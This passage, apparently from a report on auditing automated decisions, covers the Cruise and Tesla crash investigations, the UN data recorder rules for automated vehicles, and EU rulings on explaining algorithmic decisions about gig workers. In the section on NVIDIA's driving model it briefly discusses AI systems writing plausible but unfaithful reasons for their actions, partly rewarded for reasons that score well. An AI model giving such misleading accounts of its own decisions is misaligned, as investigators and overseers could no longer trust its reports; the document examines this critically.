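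The DMV says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remember playing the full version, with interruptions, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic search of the presenter's computer couldn't establish which account was right. Cruise had nine camera views of the crash but no reliable record of what it had shown the DMV the next morning. It gave the DMV the full video on 13 October, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

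Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that its report also does not cover GM's internal discussions. Some of the report's own evidence suggests a different conclusion. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said something like "we dodged a bullet" after coming out of the DMV meeting.

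In November 2024, in a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for the incomplete reports. The CPUC could also have fined Cruise $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500 in June 2024. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of that size. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It cut its staff heavily within months, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

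Cruise's own engineers understood the crash by noon the next day, so better logging in the taxi would not have prevented any of this. The regulators needed to see the data themselves instead of depending on the company's presentation. NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching the file Cruise had sent. The DMV did not receive the file until ten days later and had to learn of the dragging from another agency.

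Investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff, who monitored the taxis from Arizona, saw that evening (Fortune, 2024). According to Cruise's interview notes, one staff member saw and heard "the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of the two most relevant witnesses after Cruise had made its job cuts. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

### Key Largo, Florida, 2019

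On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing outside it, according to Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). The couple had pulled over to look at the stars, according to Kushner's *Paint It Black* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

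Autopilot is driver assistance, not an ADS, so the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible even while it steers and controls the car's speed. Tesla therefore argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who then took Tesla to court in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

They wanted the data the car had recorded just before the crash. After a collision, a Tesla sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on, as engineer Philip Koopman explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla repeatedly said it did not have this data for McGee's car.

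During the trial, news reports credited a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs with finding the crash data. A few weeks after the verdict, the Washington Post revealed that an anonymous hacker known as greentheonly had been involved. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, the plaintiffs' lawyers met him in a Starbucks near Miami airport, bringing a forensic copy of everything stored in the car's Autopilot unit. Within minutes he found the crash data, which the unit had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received its own copy moments after the crash.

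The data survived because deleting a file usually only frees its space for reuse, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. If the crash had destroyed the unit, or the car had kept running long enough afterwards to overwrite the data, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on Tesla's claim that there was nothing to find.

The plaintiffs said Tesla had either hidden or lost the missing data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data wasn't there, according to Michigan Public (2025). Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told reporters that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, The Spokesman-Review reports. The confirmation in the car's memory proves that Tesla's denials were wrong, but it can't show whether anyone at Tesla knew that at the time. Hash chains and signatures would not have settled this, since the dispute was over whether the record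 existed.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla had never faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in a litigated case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It is hard to tell how much the recovered data influenced the jury, but the defence law firm WSHB concludes from the case that companies risk punitive damages if they promise too much in their marketing.

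Tesla called the verdict wrong and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, so Tesla's remaining option in court was to appeal.

### How long it took, and who could read the data

| Crash | Time from crash to reconstruction | Who could read the detailed data |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 20 months to the NTSB's final report | Uber, and the NTSB with Uber's help |
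| San Francisco | Under 15 hours to Cruise's first full analysis, 10 weeks to Exponent's report, 16 weeks to publication | Cruise, and Exponent with Cruise's help |
| Key Largo | More than six years to the verdict | Tesla, and eventually a hacker working for the plaintiffs |

These times are not directly comparable. The NTSB's 20 months also included examining Uber's management and Arizona's oversight of testing, and a civil case can take years to reach trial. Exponent worked much faster, but noted that its short timetable had kept it from evaluating every relevant part of the software.

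Still, the technical work could be quick once someone had both the data and the means to read it. Cruise's engineers had charted the taxi's movements by noon the next day, and the hacker needed only minutes. Most of the delay in Key Largo came from obtaining the data.

Investigators also need software that can interpret a log file, and sometimes only the file's owner has it. The NTSB worked from Uber's summary and playback. Exponent viewed the taxi's data in Cruise's own visualisation tool, with Cruise's engineers available to explain the system. The hacker could read the Tesla's data without the manufacturer's help only because he had spent years learning how Teslas store it. The logs were machine-readable by the companies' own software. For an outside auditor to read them too, the manufacturer would have to publish the format or supply the data with software to read it. New UN rules for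 automated vehicles set out some of what an ADS must record.

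## The UN data recorder rule for automated vehicles

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The rules require every vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS) to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the ADS was driving and what happened around events such as collisions. According to UN News (2026), the aim is to have safety-relevant data "available for oversight".

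Regulators will depend heavily on this data because the rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS is safe enough for the road. An authority that approves a car largely based on this argument needs a way to check later whether it was right.

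### When the rules take effect

The forum adopted much the same requirements in two forms because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other members accept the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The committees for both agreements voted in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

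Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later, on 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but the formal notification determines the date.

Regulation 26 has no single start date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should begin a national process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and a country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. China's representative said in January that China was writing its own regulation, based on the draft but more detailed. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement, so a robotaxi in California will need this recorder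 only if American law comes to require it. So far NHTSA has asked the public for comments on the draft.

### What the recorder keeps

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, already required a simpler DSSAD. The recorder logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and detected collisions, each with a time stamp accurate to within one second.

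The recorder's data can settle many arguments about who was driving, but its time stamps are accurate only to one second, which is a long time in a crash. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. In such a crash, the time stamps might show that the handover came before the collision, but not whether the driver had a tenth of a second or a full second to react.

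The new rules add detailed data around what they call a triggering event. The contents below come from GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* and the later amendments:

| Record | When the DSSAD makes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Each time one occurs | An ADS feature switching on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions the ADS was designed for, a fallback response |
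| Time-series data | Around a triggering event, such as a collision | The vehicle's motion and information from its sensors |
| Images | From 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it | Camera pictures |

A fallback response is what the ADS does when it can't continue normally, for example stopping at the side of the road. The working group moved its guidance on these records into an annex of each regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the corrections that followed. The draft left blank whether images were compulsory, and a correction in April 2026 filled in "Mandatory".

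The record of whether the ADS was on is the simplest entry and may also be the most useful in court. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, write that if the ADS was in control, the manufacturer would be legally liable instead of the person on board. In Great Britain, the liable party would be the company authorised to put the self-driving car on the road. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a British transport research company that the UK government hired to advise on the recorder.

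They also explain that an ordinary crash recorder, which most new cars already have, isn't enough because it typically saves data only after a crash severe enough to set off the airbags. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not do that, but a DSSAD has to cover these collisions too.

The seven seconds after the event matter as much as those before it. In the San Francisco crash, the distance and speed suggest that the taxi dragged the woman for roughly four seconds. A recorder like this one would probably have captured images of all the dragging.

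### Who can get at the data

The new rules should make it less likely that plaintiffs need a hacker to read a car's data, as those in the Key Largo case did. The provisions in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* require DSSAD data to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a published standard. The vehicle must also show its user when the ADS was switched on and off, though data protection law may restrict access to the exact times.

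An investigator who copies the file through a standard interface still has to know what each field means. SAE, an American engineering standards body, published a common format in *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), with a minimum set of data and a definition for each element. One reason SAE gave was that the automated driving system may be the only witness to a collision. The format is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it.

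Manufacturers may store the data in the vehicle or elsewhere. A copy on a server survives if the car burns. This matters because the working group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage when it met in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). But an investigator then has to ask the manufacturer for the file, and Tesla's mistaken denials in the Key Largo case show that the manufacturer's answer may be wrong. Much depends on what "readily accessible" means in practice, which the working group left to a separate guidance document. That document is easier to amend than the regulation but carries less legal weight.

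DSSADs also need protection against tampering, but this can't correct an entry that was false when it was recorded. The images can help reveal such errors because they show the road itself, however the ADS classified the objects on it. In Tempe, investigators could compare Uber's logged classifications with video from the car's forward-facing camera. The new rules require such images from every vehicle with an ADS.

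### Why TRL left out the planning stage

Conventional driving software works in stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into commands for the steering and brakes. TRL advised the UN group to record what the ADS perceived, what it commanded and how the vehicle then moved, but to leave out the planning.

TRL's view was that DSSAD data should show whether an incident needs further investigation, but doesn't have to explain it completely. TRL sorted the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" and tried to keep the burden on manufacturers low. The plan is the closest thing in the car to a reason for its actions, but planning data is hard to standardise because each manufacturer's planner works differently, whereas every car has a speed and a brake command.

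An investigator can learn a good deal by comparing the records with one another. Chen and Hynd describe looking for inconsistencies between what the ADS intended, what it did and what the manufacturer had claimed in its safety case. For a car that hits a stopped lorry, the comparisons might turn out like this:

| Comparison | Mismatch | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Images and perceived objects | The lorry is visible in the images but missing from the ADS's list of objects | Perception |
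| Perceived objects and commands | The ADS listed the lorry but did not command the brakes | Planning |
| Commands and motion | The ADS commanded hard braking, but the car barely slowed | Brakes, tyres or road surface |
| Behaviour and safety case | The manufacturer had claimed that the ADS would slow for a lorry at that distance | The safety case and the tests behind it |

In the second row, the investigator can infer that planning probably failed, but has no planning data to show how. To find out, they have to ask the manufacturer, which may not have kept the plans.

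The choice can mislead investigators when the other records look consistent. In Tempe, for example, only the logged plans showed that the car was slowing for a right turn and not for the woman. Investigators would still have had reason to look further, because the ADS detected something more than five seconds before impact and didn't brake for it. But they might close a less obvious case too soon. A short summary of the current plan, such as "turning right at the next junction", would take up little space and remove this kind of doubt.

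### A stopped car on a motorway at night

One of TRL's examples shows why the length of the recording matters. A car is driving at 110 km/h on a motorway at night towards stationary vehicles that its sensors could detect 6 to 7 seconds away, which is about 180 to 210 metres at that speed.

Suppose that the vehicles become detectable at 7 seconds, that the ADS does nothing until it is 50 metres away, and that it then brakes at 7 m/s². It hits them at about 55 km/h. Braking stretches out the last part of the approach, so the impact comes about 7.5 seconds after the vehicles first became detectable. What an investigator sees depends on when the recording starts:

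| Recording starts | Distance to the stopped vehicles | Steady braking that would have stopped the car from there | What the recording shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before impact | 75 m | 6.2 m/s² | Less than a second of delay, then hard braking |
| 5 seconds | 136 m | 3.4 m/s² | Nearly 3 seconds without braking |
| 7 seconds | 197 m | 2.4 m/s² | Nearly 5 seconds without braking |
| 10 seconds | 289 m | 1.6 m/s² | The whole approach, including the moment the vehicles became detectable |

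In the shortest recording, the ADS appears to meet a sudden hazard and react fairly quickly. The longer recordings show that it could have stopped with moderate braking but did not do so.

TRL recommended 10 seconds, but the final rule requires images from 7 seconds before the event. The working group agreed on the recording intervals in Seoul in February 2026, after European regulators and the industry each submitted proposals (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026). In this example, the images would show the missed chance but begin half a second after the vehicles became detectable. An investigator would have to use other evidence to work out how long the ADS could have detected them.

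The compromise works less well when a car brakes early but too gently. If the ADS had started slowing at 2 m/s² as soon as it could detect the vehicles, it would have hit them at about 32 km/h almost 11 seconds later. Even a 10-second recording would miss the decision to brake so lightly. Still, 7 seconds is longer than the 5 seconds of pre-crash speed data that the UN rule on ordinary crash recorders requires, and it covers most of the cases that TRL was worried about.

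The images also have to be sharp enough. If a camera covers 120 degrees, a car 197 metres away is about three pixels across in a picture 640 pixels wide, and about eight in one 1,920 pixels wide. Three pixels are too few to identify a stopped car at night. The right resolution was still under debate when the regulation was adopted, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026).

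### How much data is too much?

CLEPA, which represents Europe's car parts suppliers, welcomed the new rules but had reservations about the recorder. Its *Shaping the standard* warns that requiring "excessive or non-essential data retention" would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and slow compliance, but gives no figures.

By a rough estimate, the storage needed depends mostly on how often the recorder saves something. If a car has six cameras that each produce 5 megabits of video a second, a 14-second recording from all six takes up about 53 megabytes. A car that saves only collisions will rarely fill a gigabyte. If an oversensitive trigger goes off ten times a day, the same car will collect about 95 gigabytes in six months, nearly all of it useless.

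The industry's complaint about heavy vehicles is stronger than its general one. Lorries and buses often have no airbags to signal a crash, and their existing recorders respond to events such as sudden deceleration. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is a poor sign of a crash and far too sensitive a trigger for data that has to be kept for months. The associations would accept a detected collision as a trigger, together with an airbag signal where there is one or a new trigger designed for the purpose. This would sharply reduce the amount of data stored while still recording crashes.

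However, it would also exclude near misses, which some regulators want to record. If a fault leads to one collision for every hundred near misses, a recorder that saves only collisions will probably have no record of the fault until someone has been hurt. Recording near misses would also give regulators more events to check a safety case against. Chen and Hynd list near misses and emergency manoeuvres among the events that the data should help regulators understand.

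A near miss is hard to define in a way that software can recognise. A November 2025 paper from the European Commission, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. But if the car in front is about to turn off the road, the time to collision can be low even though nobody is in danger. Raising the threshold catches more real near misses but also causes more false alarms.

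The working group left near misses for a second phase. At its March 2026 meeting, it concluded that the concept and its contribution to safety still needed clarifying, and it scheduled further discussion of the second phase for October. The delay seems reasonable for a rule that has to work in many countries, but it means the first recorders will mostly document failures after they happen.

The regulators did win a similar argument over ordinary crash recorders. At the same March meeting, the group chose ten readings a second over two because investigators need the detail to reconstruct crashes, although the industry objected to the burden. A car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres between readings at two a second and 3 metres at ten a second.

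### Driving models without a planning stage

In its advice, TRL assumed that driving software has separate stages. Some developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, now use end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into a driving path. Such a model has no separate planner whose output a recorder could save, so leaving planning out of the DSSAD loses less information than it would in an older system.

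Perception is a bigger problem. An end-to-end model doesn't need a list of objects to drive. Many developers train it to produce one as an extra output, but the list may differ from what the model used to choose its path. If the list includes a stopped lorry and the car doesn't brake, an investigator can no longer conclude that perception worked and planning failed, because the part of the network that produced the path may not have used the information about the lorry.

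End-to-end models are also harder to repair. Uber could fix the tracking fault behind the Tempe crash by changing a known part of its software. When an end-to-end model fails, the cause may be that its training data had too few examples of some kind of scene. The developer can add examples and retrain the model, but this may also change how the car behaves in other situations.

Japan has been collecting views on these models from governments and industry for the UN working group. Its late-2026 update, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers topics including explainability, root-cause analysis (tracing a failure back to the defect that produced it), safety in unknown situations, and training data and retraining. Most of those consulted thought that Regulation 185 already applied to end-to-end systems in general and that such systems should not become a special case. They also recognised explainability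 as important.

Japan now proposes to study explainability as a basis for root-cause analysis and corrective action. It wants to move to the second step of a three-step plan. In that step, countries would discuss possible responses, including changes to Regulation 185 or its guidance. The group has separately asked for authority to draft amendments to both regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

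Tying explainability to root causes is a good choice because it sets a practical test. An explanation is useful if it helps an engineer find the defect and check that the repair worked, whether or not a passenger finds it convincing. The idea that end-to-end models need no special treatment is harder to accept. The same legal duties can apply to them as to other systems, but an investigator can learn less about an end-to-end model from the same recorded fields.

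### A model that writes reasons as it drives

One possible answer is to have the model write out its reasons while it drives. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes such a model. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for the car's next move, and then generates a path for the next few seconds. For example, it might write that the car should slow down because a cyclist is moving into its lane.

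NVIDIA first trained the model on examples that link a driving decision to its causes. Each decision comes from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes, and its causes must be visible before the decision. Without this rule, the people and programs that label the recordings could easily explain a decision by something that happened afterwards.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. A larger model scored the quality of the written reasons, and other rewards covered the quality of the path and its agreement with the reason. To measure agreement, a program translated the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and checked whether they matched the written reason. Agreement rose from 62% to 85%.

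The model was fast enough to drive while writing reasons. In a test car, it took 99 milliseconds to produce a reason and a path, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 3 metres. The reasons would also need little storage. Over a 14-second recording, ten short reasons a second would add perhaps 30 kilobytes to the 53 megabytes of video estimated earlier.

An investigator should still treat these reasons with caution, because at 85% agreement, about one path in seven does not match the reason written just before it. These mismatches are easy to find, and a recorder could flag them automatically. The investigator could then start with the flagged cases, such as one where the written reason is to yield but the car accelerates.

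Cases where the reason matches the action are harder to judge, because the measure can confirm that the car slowed down as stated but not that the cyclist was the cause. The model might have slowed the car because of a shadow on the road and mentioned the cyclist because cyclists often appear in good explanations. As with the trading agent's claim about market trends, a plausible reason can fit the action and still be false. NVIDIA's training also rewarded reasons that another model rated as good, which gives the model some incentive to write reasons that score well.

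To find out, an investigator could rerun the model in a simulator without the cyclist. This requires the model version that was driving and its original sensor input at full quality. A DSSAD is likely to hold only camera images, possibly at a lower resolution than the model used, so the rest would have to come from the manufacturer. If Japan's work leads to an amendment, a duty to keep the model version and the full input after a serious crash would probably help root-cause analysis more than a new field for written reasons.

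## Explaining automated decisions about drivers and couriers

Someone who loses their income because software closed their account needs an explanation they can dispute, whereas a crash investigator needs one that leads to a defect. In cases about drivers who work through apps, European courts have ruled on what companies owe people who lose their income this way. The software in these cases offers jobs, sets pay, rates work and suspends accounts. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

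Most of the cases rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system.

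### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that London drivers had brought with the help of their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Two were against Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and one was against the Dutch arm of Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted their personal data and an explanation of the software that made decisions about them.

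| Case | Software at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, access to data | Matching of drivers with passengers, fares set before the trip, average ratings | Uber had to explain the decisions and hand over data |
| Uber, closed accounts | Fraud detection | Three of the four drivers won |
| Ola | Fraud probability scores, earning profiles, allocation of rides | Ola had to explain the decisions and hand over data |

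In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The court therefore sided with the lawyers who thought the GDPR requires reasons as well as a general description.

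Uber's batched matching system shows why weights "at an aggregated level" may be as much as a driver can expect. It collects requests for a short time, then assigns several drivers at once. Suppose Driver 1 is 2 minutes from Passenger A and 3 minutes from Passenger B, while Driver 2 is 3 minutes from A and 9 from B. If each passenger in turn gets the nearest free driver, Driver 1 collects A and Driver 2 collects B, for a total wait of 11 minutes. Swapping them cuts the total to 6, but Driver 1 loses Passenger A despite being closer. The full reason includes Driver 2's position at the time. Uber could explain that the software minimises total waiting time, and how much other factors count, without revealing anyone else's position.

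The court also held that a PDF, the format Uber had used for some of the data, is not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A union that wants to compare the records of hundreds of drivers needs files that software can sort.

Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber said details of its fraud checks would help cheats to evade them and competitors to copy them. The worry about cheats is reasonable, since a driver who knows exactly how many cancelled trips set off a fraud alert can stop just below that number. But the companies had used the trade secrets argument to refuse all information, which the court found neither necessary nor proportionate. They could describe the main factors without disclosing the details.

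In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for its delay in complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Human review that was "purely symbolic"

The drivers won, but the court held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš disagrees, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

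Because of this limit, a company can avoid the duty to explain if it shows that a person made the decision. Uber tried this in the case about closed accounts. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules to flag suspicious drivers. Uber said that two members of its risk team then reviewed each case and that its protocols required them to consider other facts. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

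The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the review by its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator puts it. The court had no concrete examples of the team speaking to a driver before deciding, and no figures on how often it did. It saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

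Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed, although the court did not establish that nobody had looked at the three files. A decision trace could have helped if it recorded who reviewed each case, what they looked at and what they decided. Figures on how often reviewers overruled the software would have been even more useful. If reviewers clear 150 of every 1,000 drivers the software flags, the review probably matters. If they clear none, either the software is extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers are approving whatever it proposes.

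In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed.

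Uber denies that its software ever removed anyone permanently without human review. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the decisions affected. Good records could largely settle the dispute about permanent removals by showing whether someone reviewed each account before it closed.

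### Foodinho's two fines in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. The first fine, published in July 2021, was €2.6 million. Foodinho had not properly told its riders (19,000 of them, according to PYMNTS) how its algorithms managed them, and it had no adequate safeguards to ensure that its ratings of their work were accurate and fair. According to GRC World Forums, riders also had no procedure for reaching a human or contesting a decision, such as one that excluded them from work.

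The Garante treated accuracy separately from explanation. That summer it also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and ordered the company to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct, as JD Supra reports. A rider can't do this check because it requires results for many riders.

The second Foodinho case began after a rider died in an accident during a delivery in 2022. Foodinho then sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Garante Privacy (2024) opened the investigation on its own initiative and sent the financial police to inspect the company's documents and databases. The inspectors could therefore look at the data themselves, which the regulators in the Cruise case could not do at first.

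In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. According to Eurofound (2024), it found, among other things, that Foodinho sent standardised messages when it blocked or deactivated an account. A standard message about a breach of terms may be accurate, but it doesn't tell a courier which term they broke or what evidence the company has.

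Each fine comes to roughly €140 per courier, and the first one did not stop the problems. Foodinho did not contest the measures the Garante ordered in 2024 and said it would pay the fine at a reduced rate. Centro Diritti Umani reports that Foodinho asked for more time because the changes were technically complex, and that the Garante gave it another 90 days.

### What the EU's highest court requires

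The leading judgment on explanations comes from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK showed very good credit. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

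An Austrian court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data were assigned the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to supply the scores it calculated by the same rule during the six months before and the six months after CK's score.

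In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated.

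The court suggested that an explanation might be enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. A suspended courier could be told, "You were late on 12 of your last 100 deliveries. With 10 or fewer, your account would have stayed open." The courier could then check the count, point out that a restaurant caused three of the delays, and ask for the decision to be reversed.

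The words "actually applied" matter most for an auditor because they make faithfulness part of the legal standard. The court held that if the real result differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had reported to CK, the company had to explain how the real result came about. This standard would be hard to meet for a language model that explains its own decisions, because models often leave out what influenced them.

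CK could not easily tell whether an explanation met that test, so the expert wanted other people's scores. Under the court's solution, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

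This is somewhat more favorable to companies than the Amsterdam rulings. According to BDK Advokati, the Amsterdam court thought the GDPR's exception for trade secrets applied only to copies of personal data, not to explanations. The Court of Justice accepts that trade secrets can also limit an explanation, but the company can no longer decide that for itself.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice had already widened the range of decisions that need explaining. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same reasoning might cover a fraud score that a company's own reviewers nearly always follow, but *SCHUFA* concerned a score passed from one company to another.

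### The Platform Work Directive

EU Directive 2024/2831, usually called the Platform Work Directive, deals with this gap more directly. It gives people who work through apps rights over decisions that software took or supported, so a company can't escape the duty to explain just by adding a reviewer. Its main duties for platforms are these:

| Duty | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers which automated systems it uses, what kinds of decision they make, and the main factors and their relative importance |
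| Explanation | Explain a significant decision on request, and give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect |
| Human decision | Have a person take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Review | Answer a worker's challenge in writing within two weeks |
| Monitoring | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, including their effects on equal treatment |

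The first four duties mainly help a worker understand and dispute a decision. The last requires the platform to evaluate its decisions collectively, and workers' representatives have a right to take part. Two years is a long time between evaluations of software that a platform may change every week. The EU AI Act separately requires logging for AI systems that manage workers, and those logs could supply some of the data for these evaluations.

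EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the other countries were debating bills at the start of December, and France was still drafting one.

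Germany's upper house of parliament recently had to ask the government for a draft. It also suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly, an idea Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support in *Employees without Employers*. Many couriers in Germany work for subcontractors, so the company that directs them through its app may not be their employer, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a decision.

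A directive generally binds private companies only through national law. A courier in Berlin can already use the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard against a platform, but will probably have to wait for a German law before relying on the directive's two-week deadline for a reply.

### Why one courier's explanation can hide a pattern

Even when every courier gets a clear and accurate reason, a platform may still treat some groups worse than others. Suppose that a platform can suspend any courier who was late on more than 10 of the last 100 deliveries, but that its software often sends a warning instead. In one month, 100 local couriers and 100 foreign couriers exceed the limit. These invented figures show how many the software suspended:

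| Late deliveries out of 100 | Local couriers suspended | Foreign couriers suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| 16 or more | 12 of 40 (30%) | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Total | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

All 70 suspended couriers receive the explanation given above, with their own number of late deliveries. Each number is correct, and each courier would have kept their account with 10 or fewer late deliveries. A foreign courier who was late 12 times and confirms the count has little left to contest. That courier can't see that 52 of the 60 local couriers with similar records got only a warning.

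An auditor with all 200 records can tell whether the software treated local and foreign couriers differently. It suspended 20% of the local couriers and 50% of the foreign ones. If it treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. The foreign couriers weren't suspended more because they were late more often, since both groups have the same number of couriers in each range of late deliveries. Foreign couriers with 11 to 15 late deliveries were even suspended more often than local couriers with 16 or more.

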